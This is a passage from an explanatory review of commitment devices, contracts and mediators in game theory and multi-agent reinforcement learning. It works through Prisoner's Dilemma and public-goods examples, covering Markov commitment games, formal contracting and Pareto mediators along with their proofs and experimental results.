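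This version reaches every combination of payoffs that players can produce by randomising independently, provided that each gets at least its minmax payoff. Independent randomisation sometimes rules out the best outcomes. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. They get 2 points each if both fight and nothing if both give way, while a lone fighter gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. A shared lottery with equal odds over who gives way gives each an average of 5 points. If they randomise independently, with the same probability of fighting, they average at most 3⅛ each, because they sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. The restriction makes no difference in the running game, because each player's choice adds a fixed amount to each payoff, so average payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates.

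But comparing texts is a crude test. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls the resulting equilibria extremely fragile, because two slightly different versions of the same program defect against each other even if both were written to cooperate. The paper counts language models with human-written prompts among the possible players. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removed the need for identical text by building programs that use provability logic to reason about each other's code. These programs can cooperate with programs unlike themselves, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

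### When players have private information

The results so far assume that players know each other's payoffs. Kalai and colleagues also give an example in which commitment devices pass on information. A treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and it takes two people to dig it up. Player 1 knows whether it is in the first place, and player 2 knows whether it is in the second. If they cannot communicate, they find the treasure at most two times in three.

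Now each player chooses between two devices, one stubborn and one flexible. The stubborn device sends its owner home. The flexible device sends its owner to the other player's home if the other player chose the stubborn device, and to the third place if both chose the flexible one. If each player chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise, they always meet at the treasure.

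These two players want the same thing. When interests conflict, a player may gain by hiding what it knows. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, proved that conditional commitments can then reach all feasible payoffs that meet two requirements. Each player must get at least what it can secure given its own information, and no player may gain by acting as if its information were different. Efficient outcomes can fail the second requirement. For instance, a buyer who values an item highly has a reason to pretend otherwise, so some sales that would benefit both sides do not happen.

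In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) add devices that let a player reveal private information conditionally. They prove a folk theorem that gives sufficient conditions for ex post efficiency without a third-party mediator. An outcome is ex post efficient if it is efficient given everything the players privately knew. Players often choose to reveal their information unconditionally, but in some of the paper's examples only conditional disclosure allows efficiency. For example, a player may be willing to share what it knows only with someone who has promised not to exploit it.

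### How order can replace conditions

The two kinds of promise differ less when players move in turn. Suppose that in the running game the row player moves first and the column player sees that move before replying. Without commitment, both still defect. But the column player can now promise to cooperate at the point in the game reached after the row player cooperates. The row player then gets −1 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, so it cooperates, and the column player also gets −1 instead of −2. This promise does not depend on any other promise. It works because the game reaches that point only if the row player cooperates.

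*Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) studies what such promises can achieve in games where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. Before play begins, a mediator goes through every decision point in a fixed order. At each one, the player who would move there knows all the commitments made so far and may commit to an action or decline. The mediator enforces the commitments but does not know the payoffs.

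One of their examples has three decision points:

1. Player 1 can stop, which gives (1, 1), or continue.
2. Player 2 can then stop, which gives (0, 3), or continue.
3. Player 1 then chooses between (3, 0) and (2, 2).

Without commitments, the players end at (1, 1). Both would prefer (2, 2), but to reach it, player 2 has to promise to continue and player 1 has to promise not to take the 3 points at the end. If they commit simultaneously, the only equilibrium outcome is still (1, 1), because player 1 would exploit a promise by player 2 to continue.

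The mediator can solve this by starting at the last decision point, where player 1 binds itself to (2, 2). Player 2 sees this and binds itself to continue, because if it bound itself to stop, player 1 would stop first and leave it with 1 point. Player 1 then continues as well. With a conditional commitment, player 2 could have promised to continue only if player 1 gave up the 3 points. It doesn't need that condition here because it promises only after seeing player 1's commitment, and player 1 knows this in advance.

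Arieli and colleagues proved that this works in every two-player game of this kind, whatever the payoffs, as long as there are no problematic ties. The mediator must visit each decision point directly after all the points that can follow from it. Every later decision is then settled by the time a player has to commit, so each action leads to one known outcome. The proof uses the fact that, with two players, if an outcome that both prefer to the current result becomes available, both do at least as well in the new result as in that outcome.

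Other orders of commitment can lead to inefficient outcomes. Suppose player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then chooses between (1, 4) and (3, 3) on the left, or between (0, 0) and (2, 2) on the right. If player 1 commits first, the result is (2, 2), although both would prefer (3, 3). If player 2 commits first, as the theorem requires, it commits to (1, 4) on the left and, in effect as a threat, to (0, 0) on the right. Player 1 then goes left and gets 1 point. This outcome is efficient, but player 1 would have got 2 points if neither player could commit.

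Ishii found that seeing earlier commitments can also matter in Renou's model. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009), in *Bilateral commitment*, concluded that the number of commitment rounds does not affect which outcomes players can reach, but Ishii disputes this for games with finitely many actions. In a game with five actions per player, one round of non-random commitments gives each player at most 2 points, while four rounds can give them 9 and 10. The players reach these higher payoffs by taking turns giving up tempting actions, with each concession making the next one safe.

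### The limit at four players

With four players, no order leads to an efficient outcome in every game. Arieli and colleagues proved this by constructing a game tree for which every order leads to an inefficient outcome under some payoffs. The following game from their proof shows how this happens. Payoffs are listed by player number.

| Player 1's move | Who decides next | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
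| Left | Player 3 | (3, 3, 3, 3) or (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Right, after which player 2 goes left | Player 4 | (4, 4, −3, 4) or (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Right, after which player 2 goes right | Player 3 | (−1, −1, −1, −1) or (2, 5, −2, −2) |

Player 3 commits first, at the decision point on the left. If it chose 3 points for everyone, player 4 would bind itself to (4, 4, −3, 4), which players 1 and 2 also prefer, and player 3 would end up with −3. To prevent this, player 3 could threaten to choose (2, 5, −2, −2), which would tempt player 2 away, but the threat would not work because player 1 would rather go left and take its 3 points.

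If player 3 instead commits to 1 point for everyone on the left, player 1 would accept the 2 points on the right, which makes player 3's threat against player 4 credible. Player 4 then has to commit to (0, 0, 0, 0) to avoid getting −2. Player 1 goes left, and everyone gets 1 point although 3 points each were available, because player 3 chose the worse outcome to make its threat credible.

Despite this result, committing in reverse order leads to an efficient outcome for any number of players, including four, in games where each player in turn either ends the game or passes it on. For games in general, Arieli and colleagues left the three-player case open.

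In a draft marked as preliminary, Xiong responded to the four-player result by making commitments conditional again. The players negotiate for up to K rounds. In each round they announce commitments one after another and then vote, and the commitments bind only if everyone accepts. If no round ends in agreement, they play the original game without commitments.

An extra round never makes a player worse off, because any player can veto the first proposal and still get what they would have got with K − 1 rounds. As long as the outcome is inefficient, an extra round makes the players better off. Payoffs in a finite game cannot rise forever, so with enough rounds the players reach an efficient outcome, again ignoring ties. Xiong's result holds for any number of players.

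The veto also protects against threats. In the left-or-right game above, player 1 would reject any proposal that gave it less than the 2 points it gets without commitments. The only efficient outcome that gives both players at least 2 points is (3, 3), so enough rounds of negotiation would lead to it.

### Enforcement, legibility and fixed rules

All these results assume that players cannot break their promises. In Arieli and colleagues' model, a mediator enforces every commitment, and Xiong assumes a penalty worse for everyone than any outcome of the game. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether an outside body or the players themselves would supply the devices, which they present as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life.

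The theory also assumes that players can observe each other's commitments correctly. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice removes the advantage of moving first. A follower who is already sure what the first mover has done will dismiss a contrary observation as an error, so the first mover can't influence the follower by choosing differently.

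Conditional promises can tolerate more noise, because a committed player responds mechanically to what it reads. Suppose that, in the running game, each player's device has probability ε of misreading whether the other player is committed. Two committed players get −1 − ε each on average, while an uncommitted defector facing a committed player gets −2 + 2ε, so committing remains better if ε is below 1/3. This result covers only accidental errors. A defector that can reliably pass as committed gets 0 and leaves its partner with −3.

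Finally, someone has to write the rules for a conditional commitment. In the running example, a commitment device only has to check whether the other player has made the same promise, and then cooperate or defect. In a sequential social dilemma, cooperation is a whole policy, and the actions it requires may change with the state of the environment. Zhu and colleagues object that conditional commitment mechanisms typically use fixed rules designed for particular, simple games. They also consider it impractical to require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code. In their approach, agents learn what to propose and when to bind themselves, and reveal only what they propose to do in the current state.

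## Learning to commit: Markov commitment games

Zhu and colleagues, who presented their work at the AISTATS conference in 2025, build the decision to commit into every step of a Markov game. They call the result a Markov commitment game. Each step has three stages:

1. Every agent observes the state and proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and accepts or refuses them as a package.
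3. If everyone has accepted, each agent takes the action it proposed. If anyone has refused, all agents choose their actions freely.

The environment enforces accepted plans, so agents cannot deviate from them. Rewards and the next state depend only on the actions taken, so proposals affect them only by changing what the agents do. Commitments last one step, and then the agents make new proposals.

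Each agent has three policies:

| Policy | Depends on | Determines |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal policy φ | The state | Which action to propose |
| Commitment policy ψ | The state and all proposals | Whether to accept |
| Action policy π | The state | What to do without an agreement |

The unanimity rule makes commitment conditional, since an agent that accepts a plan promises to do its part only if all the others promise to do theirs. These promises cannot contradict each other because every agent votes yes or no on the same plan. Xiong's negotiation model has a similar vote, but here the agents propose and vote simultaneously, with one round per step.

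Zhu and colleagues discuss an earlier scheme in which a plan took effect only if all agents proposed the same actions for the whole group. In a Markov commitment game, each agent proposes only its own part of the plan.

### Mutual cooperation as an equilibrium

Zhu and colleagues test their method on the running game, with the same payoffs. They prove that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once the commitment stages exist. The proof uses the following strategy:

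- Propose cooperation.
- Accept if the co-player has proposed cooperation, and otherwise refuse.
- Defect if there is no agreement.

If both players follow it, each gets −1. Now suppose that only the column player follows it and the row player tries something else:

1. The row player proposes defection. The column player refuses and defects, so the row player gets −2 at most.
2. The row player proposes cooperation but then refuses the plan. The column player again defects, and the row player again gets −2 at most.
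3. The row player proposes cooperation and accepts, but changes what it would do without an agreement. This makes no difference because there is an agreement, so it still gets −1.

Choosing at random among these options can't help, since it only averages their payoffs. The same argument applies to the column player, so neither player gains by deviating.

Zhu and colleagues call this equilibrium Pareto-dominant, by which they mean Pareto-efficient. It is also dominant in the stronger sense that no other equilibrium is better for either player. A plan in which one player cooperates alone can't take effect in equilibrium, because that player would get −3 and could get at least −2 by refusing the plan and defecting. Every equilibrium therefore leads to mutual cooperation, mutual defection or a random mixture of the two.

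The strategy requires no memory or patience. Unlike tit-for-tat, it makes only credible threats, because a player who refuses to be exploited gets −2 instead of −3.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because of the unanimity rule. If the column player refuses every plan, the row player can't create an agreement alone, and its best action without one is to defect. But the row player has no reason to refuse either. Suppose both have proposed cooperation, both would defect without an agreement, and the column player accepts with probability p. Accepting then gives the row player

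−1 · p − 2 · (1 − p) = p − 2

on average, while refusing gives −2. Accepting is better by p points. In the original game, defecting was better by 1 point however likely the co-player was to cooperate. Here, any chance that the co-player will accept gives a learner a reason to accept too, though the incentive is weak when p is small.

### Differentiable commitment learning

Zhu and colleagues propose a learning method called differentiable commitment learning. Each agent i trains a neural network to estimate Qⁱ(s, a), its expected return if the agents take joint action a in state s and then follow their current policies. Training reduces the squared difference between these estimates and the returns the agent later receives. The agent can use the same network to estimate the value of both the proposed plan m and the actions a that the agents would choose without an agreement. In a single round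 of the running game, Q is the payoff table.

Let A be 1 if every agent accepts and 0 otherwise. The value of what happens at a step is then

Wⁱ = A · Qⁱ(s, m) + (1 − A) · Qⁱ(s, a)

Estimating Q for the joint action partly avoids the changing environment that a naive learner faces, because the estimate is conditioned on the other agents' current actions. In longer games, Q still depends on everyone's later actions, so it keeps changing during training.

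The agents improve their three policies using policy gradients, which show how to change a policy's parameters to increase its expected return. Below, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters of the policy being updated, and E is the average over sampled steps. The formulas hold up to a constant factor.

For the action policy, the gradient is

E[(1 − A) · Qⁱ(s, a) · ∇ log πⁱ(aⁱ | s)]

This makes actions more likely if high returns tend to follow them. Only steps without an agreement count, because the action policy has no effect when agents agree. So once agents agree almost every time, they stop learning what to do when they don't.

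For the commitment policy, let cⁱ be 1 if agent i accepts and 0 if it refuses, and let Bⁱ be 1 if all the other agents accept and 0 otherwise. The gradient is

E[Wⁱ · ∇ log ψⁱ(cⁱ | s, m) + Bⁱ · (Qⁱ(s, m) − Qⁱ(s, a)) · ∇cⁱ]

The first term makes the agent's decision more likely if a high return followed it. The second term compares the plan with what would happen without it, and applies only if the agent's own answer determines whether the plan goes ahead.

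The proposal policy has the longest formula, because a proposal also affects whether the others accept:

E[Wⁱ · (∇ log φⁱ(mⁱ | s) + Σ ∇ log ψʲ(cʲ | s, m)) + (Qⁱ(s, m) − Qⁱ(s, a)) · Σ Bʲ · ∇cʲ]

Both sums run over all agents j, including i. An agent uses them to calculate how a small change in its proposal would affect everyone's willingness to accept, and how that would affect its own return. Zhu and colleagues describe this as differentiating through the other agents' commitment policies. The agent accounts for how others will respond to a proposal now, but not for how the proposal will affect what they learn.

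A yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, because a small change in a proposal usually leaves the answer the same and occasionally flips it. Zhu and colleagues therefore use Gumbel-Softmax, a standard technique that adds random noise to the scores for accepting and refusing, then turns the scores into weights, such as 0.9 and 0.1, that change smoothly. A temperature setting controls how close the weights are to 0 and 1. These smoothed decisions only approximate real ones, although Zhu and colleagues describe their gradients as unbiased.

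In the running game, a player's best proposal depends on how likely the other player is to accept it. Suppose the column player always proposes cooperation, the row player accepts every plan, and both defect if they don't reach an agreement. The column player accepts mutual cooperation with probability p and accepts being exploited with probability q. The row player then gets p − 2 on average for proposing cooperation and 2q − 2 for proposing defection, so proposing cooperation is better only if p > 2q.

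An untrained column player might accept each plan half the time. The row player would then average −1.5 for proposing cooperation and −1 for proposing defection, so it would start learning to propose defection. Meanwhile, the column player learns that it loses 1 point by accepting exploitation and gains 1 point by accepting mutual cooperation. As q falls and p rises, cooperation becomes the better proposal, but the agents may already have stopped proposing it. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by rewarding random behaviour early in training.

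### Encouraging acceptable proposals

Zhu and colleagues also add what they call incentive-compatible constraints, to help agents find agreements that benefit everyone:

E[Qⁱ(s, m)] ≥ E[Qⁱ(s, a)] for every agent i

On average, the proposed plan should be worth at least as much to each agent as having no agreement. The agents can always meet this condition by proposing what they would do anyway. The algorithm does not strictly enforce it, but adds a penalty to the objective of each proposal policy:

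λ · Σ min(0, E[Qʲ(s, m)] − E[Qʲ(s, a)])

The sum again runs over all agents, and the Lagrange multiplier λ weights the penalty. Zhu and colleagues use λ = 1 in the constrained version and λ = 0 in the plain one.

In the example above, the row player initially did half a point better by proposing defection. That plan would give the column player −3 instead of −2, a shortfall of 1 point. With λ = 1, the penalty for each such proposal is 1 point, which outweighs the half-point advantage, so the row player learns to propose cooperation from the start.

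The penalty also counts the other agents' losses, so the constrained agents are not purely selfish when they make proposals. In this respect the method resembles the changed preferences discussed earlier. Zhu and colleagues argue that the constraint does not sacrifice self-interest, since agents can still refuse any plan that is bad for them. Still, the version without the constraint is the better test of whether selfish agents learn to cooperate.

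In the centralised version of the method, agents can access each other's policies and value estimates during training. In the decentralised version, each agent builds its own models of the others. It fits their value functions to the returns it sees them receive, and updates its models of their policies using the same gradients as for its own policy. Each agent therefore needs to observe the others' rewards, and it assumes that they learn as it does. With ten agents, each models nine others, for a total of 90 sets of models.

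### Results with two players

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with three kinds of baseline: independent learners trained with proximal policy optimisation, agents that can agree on contracts with payments, and agents with a mediator that tries to maximise social welfare. They averaged the results over ten random seeds. All the networks were small, with two layers of 8 or 32 units.

In the running game, agents using differentiable commitment learning reached mutual cooperation and a social welfare of −2. The probabilities of proposing cooperation and accepting mutual cooperation rose to 1, and the probability of cooperating without an agreement fell to 0, so the agents had learned the strategy from the proof. Decentralised agents also reached mutual cooperation, but their behaviour fluctuated more at first because their models of each other were inaccurate.

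Independent learners soon settled on mutual defection, as did the agents with contracts. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the contract method needed a contract space designed for the game. The mediator came second when it could maximise welfare freely, but with constraints meant to protect the agents' own interests, it led to neither stable cooperation nor stable defection.

The independent learners played the original game, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Their failure shows that the commitment stages matter, but not that agents need this particular learning method to use them. A more informative baseline would let independent learners propose and accept plans too.

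The learned commitment policies also protect agents from exploitation. An agent accepts mutual cooperation and any plan in which it alone defects, but refuses to cooperate with a co-player that has proposed defection. If the co-player always proposes defection, the agent refuses, defects, and gets −2 per round, whereas an unconditional cooperator would get −3. The co-player also gets −2, one point less than it would by cooperating. Zhu and colleagues infer this from the learned policies and do not report any matches against a co-player that always defects.

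They then tested the method on a game with several states. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of four cells and move one cell at a time for 16 steps. At each step, an agent earns 1 point for every cell it has advanced from its starting point and loses 2 points for every cell the other has advanced. Advancing therefore brings the same gain and does the same harm as defecting in the running game. If both stay at their starting points, each gets 0 per step, and if both cross to the far end, each gets −3. Agents using differentiable commitment learning gradually learned to stay at their starting points, which none of the baselines did.

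### Commitments over several steps

In both of these games, agents who commit one step at a time can find an agreement that benefits everyone. The third game, which Zhu and colleagues call purely conflicting, has no such agreement. Each player either takes or yields. If one takes and the other yields, the taker gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Otherwise, both get nothing. Taking is dominant, and any one-step plan that benefits one player hurts the other.

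If the players take turns over two steps, each gains 2 points in one step and loses 1 in the other, for an average of 0.5 points per step. The game is not a social dilemma by the four conditions given earlier, because taking turns beats choosing the same action every time, and mutual yielding is no better than mutual taking.

Zhu and colleagues extended their method so that agents could propose and accept multi-step plans. In a 16-step version of the game, the agents learned to alternate and earned much more than the baselines. Zhu and colleagues describe this extension only for their own method, so the comparison mainly shows the value of longer commitments.

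Longer plans are harder to learn because there are so many of them. Two players with two actions each have 16 possible joint plans for two steps, but about 4.3 billion for 16 steps. Agents that fix their actions in advance also can't respond to surprises.

Longer commitments can make unequal agreements acceptable. Suppose the row player in the running game offers a three-step plan in which it defects once and then cooperates twice, while the column player cooperates throughout. Ignoring discounting, the row player would get −2 and the column player −5. Without an agreement, each would get −6. A column player that accepts any plan better than no agreement would accept this one, although three rounds of mutual cooperation would give it −3. The ability to refuse guarantees an agent what it would get without an agreement, but not a fair share of the gains.

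### Results with up to ten players

A similar problem may have arisen in the tests with more players. Zhu and colleagues used a public goods game in which each player decides whether to contribute 1 point to a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all players. The printed formula omits this division, but the reported results match a game that includes it. Each contribution then adds 0.5 points to social welfare, but a player always does better by keeping the point.

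Here they tested only the constrained version of their method, with five seeds and no baselines. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the rules of the game.

| Players | Training time | Agreement rate | Social welfare | Welfare if everyone contributes | Welfare with the fewest contributors who still gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 hours | 0.996 | 0.997 | 1 | 1 (2 contributors) |
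| 3 | 7 hours | 0.994 | 1.491 | 1.5 | 1.5 (3 contributors) |
| 5 | 12 hours | 0.996 | 1.989 | 2.5 | 2 (4 contributors) |
| 10 | 32 hours | 0.991 | 3.659 | 5 | 3.5 (7 contributors) |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method scales well, since the agents accepted more than 99 per cent of joint proposals in groups of every size. But an agreement can include players who proposed to contribute nothing. The welfare figures imply that about four players contributed in the group of five, and on average about seven in the group of ten.

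Selfish behaviour at the commitment stage would explain these numbers. If all five players propose to contribute, each can expect 0.5 points. If one proposes to keep its point instead, the other four accept, because they still get 0.2 each and would get nothing by refusing. The free rider gets 1.2. If a second player tries the same, the remaining three would lose 0.1 each, so they refuse. The number of free riders can therefore rise until one more would make the contributors refuse. With ten players, this leaves seven contributors with 0.05 points each and three free riders with 1.05 each.

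These outcomes are Pareto-efficient, since any change that helps the contributors hurts a free rider. They are also very unequal, and social welfare is well below its maximum. The contributors could prevent this by refusing every plan that includes a free rider, but they would give up a small gain with each refusal. This problem does not arise in the running game, because neither player gains from an agreement unless the other cooperates.

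As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the number of joint proposals grows exponentially with the number of players. With two actions each, two players have 4 possible joint proposals and ten players have 1,024. Training time rose only eightfold because the agents learn from sampled proposals instead of examining every one. With more actions or longer plans, however, they would sample a much smaller fraction of the possibilities.

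### One refusal cancels the agreement

The unanimity rule discourages refusal, because a player that refuses also loses the benefit of the others' cooperation. But it gives every player a veto. If one of the ten players always refuses, nobody receives anything, although the other nine could gain 0.35 points each by contributing without that player.

Occasional refusals also block proposals more often in larger groups. If each of ten agents independently accepts 90 per cent of proposals, all ten accept only about 35 per cent of the time. Learning also becomes harder, since an agent's answer matters only when all the others accept. If untrained agents accept half the time, an agent's answer matters in one step out of two with two players, but in only one out of 512 with ten.

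Promises could instead depend on how many others contribute. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) studies a general mechanism of this kind. Each player submits a rule stating how much it will contribute, given what the others contribute. The rule cannot reduce the player's contribution when others contribute more. The mechanism then selects the highest contributions consistent with all the rules.

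In the ten-player game, for example, every player might promise to contribute if at least six others do. All ten then contribute, and if one refuses, the other nine still do. But the player that refuses now gets 1.35 points instead of 0.5, so tolerating refusals makes free riding more attractive. If everyone promises to contribute only when all nine others do, a player gains nothing by refusing, but a single refusal again cancels all contributions.

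The paper proves that any outcome at least as good for every player as having no commitments can be an equilibrium of this mechanism, even if it is inefficient. If groups of players can also change their rules together, the stable outcomes are exactly those in the core, meaning that no group could do better on its own, and all of them are Pareto-efficient.

A simple learning process can find such outcomes. Players take turns picking their favourite outcome among those the others' current rules allow, then changing their own rule to make a counteroffer. In 100 simulations of a climate model with three countries, almost all runs came close to the core within 30 rounds, but the outcome with the highest social welfare was not in the core. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) also studies binding conditional promises and proves that a process of gradual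 improvement leads to Pareto-optimal contributions when players face the same game repeatedly. Neither mechanism deals with learning a whole policy in a Markov game.

### How far the evidence goes

Zhu and colleagues' proof covers the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they do not prove that their learning method converges in general. The grid game has only 16 possible arrangements of the two agents, and every agent sees the whole state. Harvest and Cleanup, where agents have to learn complex skills from a partial view of the map, would be much harder tests. The method also learns only from data from the agents' latest policies, which Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation.

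Another limitation, according to Zhu and colleagues, is that agents can only propose definite actions. An agent can choose its proposal at random, but it can't commit to randomising after the others accept. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a player that moves first can raise its payoff from 2 to 3.5 by committing to a random mixture of actions, but gains nothing by committing to any single action.

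There seem to be no independent replications as of October 2026. Zhu's later work includes other approaches to cooperation. For example, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies reputation, where agents help those known to have helped others.

### Enforcement outside a simulation

In a simulation, the environment can carry out an accepted plan. Outside simulations, something else must stop agents from breaking their promises. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical study of binding agreements, suggests that software agents could put collateral in escrow, post bonds they lose if they leave, or have a shared protocol execute the agreement. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which Zhu co-wrote, warns that decentralised cryptographic mechanisms for commitment create new security and integrity risks.

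Perfect enforcement can also be harmful if an agent makes a mistake or circumstances change. Neither can happen in the model in *Does the grand coalition form?*, so an agreement that is hard to leave never harms agents in this way. One-step commitments limit the harm because they expire quickly, but a 16-step plan could bind agents to actions that no longer make sense.

A penalty for breaking a promise is less rigid. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) uses one in a model where agents propose agreements to each other in pairs, so a third agent can't veto them. In each proposal, an agent promises some effort to reduce methane emissions and requests some from the other agent. An agent whose effort falls below its highest accepted commitment receives the same penalty however large the shortfall.

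In the running example, a player gains only 1 point by defecting, so a penalty of more than 1 point would keep both players to an agreement to cooperate. With a smaller penalty, a selfish player would accept the agreement, then defect and take the penalty.

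## Contracts and mediators for learning agents

A penalty for breaking a promise can go to the injured player, which turns the agreement into a contract with payments. Suppose that both players in the running game have signed a contract under which a defector pays its co-player a fine of f points. Their payoffs are then:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3 + f, −f |
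| **Row player defects** | −f, −3 + f | −2, −2 |

If both defect, the fines cancel out. Whatever the column player does, the row player gains 1 point by defecting and pays f for it, so any fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, work through the same game with a fine of 1.5, which leaves a lone defector and its victim with −1.5 each. Under this contract, both players cooperate and neither pays the fine. Each can expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it, so both have a reason to sign.

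### Formal contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues extend this idea to Markov games under the name of formal contracting. Before play begins, one designated agent proposes a contract, and every agent accepts or refuses it. If all accept, the contract changes their rewards for the rest of the game:

R′ᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), where Σ θᵢ(s, a) = 0

Here θᵢ(s, a) is the payment agent i receives when the agents take joint action a in state s, and it is negative if agent i has to pay. A contract can also include a one-off payment on signing. If any agent refuses the contract, they all play the original game. Agents that accept can still take any action, unlike in a Markov commitment game, and the contract binds them only to the payments.

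Payments make some agreements possible that promises alone would not. In a traffic game called Emergency Merge, an ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, while the cars in front of it lose 1 point each. Social welfare is highest if the cars let the ambulance pass, but they would refuse a plan that only slowed them down. With a contract, the ambulance can pay them for their delay.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that all subgame-perfect equilibria of the game with contracts maximise social welfare, under these conditions:

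- Every agent observes the full state.
- Only one agent makes proposals.
- The available contracts include every payment rule with payments of up to R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max bounds the size of any single reward.

A much smaller set of contracts is enough if the next state always reveals who has deviated from the agreed policy.

The proof uses a contract that prescribes a welfare-maximising policy and heavily fines any deviation. The proposer then sets the signing payments so that the other agents are no better off than without a contract. In the running game, the highest total payoff is −2, and the column player gets −2 without a contract. A row player with the right to propose can therefore demand 1 point from the column player on signing. Both then cooperate, and the column player ends with −2 and the row player with 0. Without payments, the best that patient players could sustain for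 the row player was close to −0.5. If the column player refuses because it gains nothing, it would still accept a demand for 0.99 points.

The claim about all equilibria also requires the assumption that agents accept a contract they prefer even when they expect another agent to refuse it. Without this assumption, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as in the Markov commitment game.

Fairness is also a problem, because the proposer keeps the entire gain. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of payments, though this may reduce welfare. Letting several agents propose contracts can make equilibria inefficient, because one agent may use its contract to steer the game into states where a later proposer has to offer it more.

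### Learning which contracts to propose

In principle, agents could learn to propose, accept and follow contracts all at once. But early in training they don't yet know how to play under a given contract, so a good contract may earn little, and the proposer may stop offering it. Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this by training in two phases, a method they call MOCA:

1. The agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to act under each, and what each is worth to them.
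2. The researchers freeze this behaviour, and the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept.

For each game, the researchers designed a family of contracts that differ in a single number. In Cleanup, this number is the payment for each piece of waste removed, and in Harvest it is the fine for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby. The agents only had to find the right payment or fine, because the researchers had already identified which behaviour was important.

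The researchers compared MOCA with selfish learners, a single controller trained to maximise the group's total reward, and ordinary training on the game with contracts. They ran each method five times.

| Game | 2 agents | 4 and 8 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both contract methods reach the optimum | Same |
| Public goods | Both contract methods far outperform selfish learners | Same, but MOCA falls behind the controller |
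| Harvest | Selfish learners do best, because the agents rarely meet | MOCA at least matches the controller |
| Cleanup | Both contract methods do well | Ordinary training falls behind; MOCA at least matches the controller |
| Emergency Merge | Both contract methods roughly match the controller | Same |

In the larger games, agents that match the controller may still fall short of the optimum. The number of joint actions the controller has to consider grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the controller may not find the optimum itself. The agents in Harvest and Cleanup also received a short list of useful facts, such as the position of the nearest apple, instead of having to learn from images.

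Another baseline let agents give each other reward at any time without a contract. It did much worse, as theory predicts, because voluntary gifts do not change a game's Nash equilibria. Results with contracts also depend on how the contracts are designed. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the contract agents settled on mutual defection in the running game.

Willis and colleagues treat contracts as one way of transferring reward, and note that transfers can be costly. Under their method, players in the running game give away more than a third of their reward every round, whereas a contract needs only the threat of a fine.

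In later work, an outside party called the principal proposes the contract. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the principal taxes five harvesters in Clean-up and divides the money equally among the cleaners it recruits. Recruiting five cleaners instead of one made learning slower and less stable. High taxes also made learning volatile, because harvesters then received less of the reward from their own actions. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents an algorithm that provably converges to subgame-perfect equilibrium, and adds small payments to keep agents from deviating when the learned estimates are slightly wrong. In some newer experiments, language models draft the contracts.

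### The Pareto mediator

Agents can also bind themselves by letting a mediator act for them. An earlier design, the punishing mediator, maximises welfare if everyone delegates and otherwise uses the delegating agents to harm those who stayed out. This can be expensive for the agents that do the punishing. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, propose a gentler rule:

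1. Each agent submits an action and states whether it delegates.
2. The mediator calculates what every delegating agent would get if all the submitted actions went ahead.
3. It replaces the delegating agents' actions with those that maximise their total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than in step 2.

In the running example, suppose both players submit defection and delegate. The submitted actions would give them −2 each, so the mediator makes both cooperate, and they get −1 each. If one had submitted cooperation instead, the mediator would have had to leave the payoffs at 0 for the defector and −3 for the cooperator, because any change would hurt the defector. Each player therefore does best by submitting defection and delegating, whatever the other player does.

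McAleer and colleagues prove that delegating an action is never worse than taking it oneself in any two-player game, but it can be worse with three players. In the version of the running game where each cooperator gives 2 points to every co-player, if all three players submit defection and delegate, the mediator makes them all cooperate and each gets 1 point. If one player does not delegate, the mediator still makes the other two cooperate, because this raises their payoffs from −2 to −1, and the player who did not delegate gets 2 points instead of 1.

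In a two-agent version of Cleanup, agents chose at the start of each episode whether to delegate all their actions to a mediator. If both did, the Pareto mediator played a joint policy trained in advance to maximise their total reward. The agents learned to delegate every time, and both the average reward and the worse-off agent's reward rose well above their levels in the original game. Agents with a punishing mediator never learned to delegate, since an agent that delegated alone usually had to spend the episode punishing the other.

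Voluntary delegation also helped when the mediator misjudged what agents wanted. In a restaurant-booking simulation based on Yelp ratings, McAleer and colleagues gave agents strong tastes that the mediator could not see. Agents who could ignore the mediator did much better than they did under a central planner that assigned everyone a table using the same ratings.

### Mediators that learn

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train the mediator together with the agents. At each step, an agent either chooses one of its usual actions or commits, letting the mediator act for it. The committed agents form a coalition, and the mediator learns a policy for every possible coalition.

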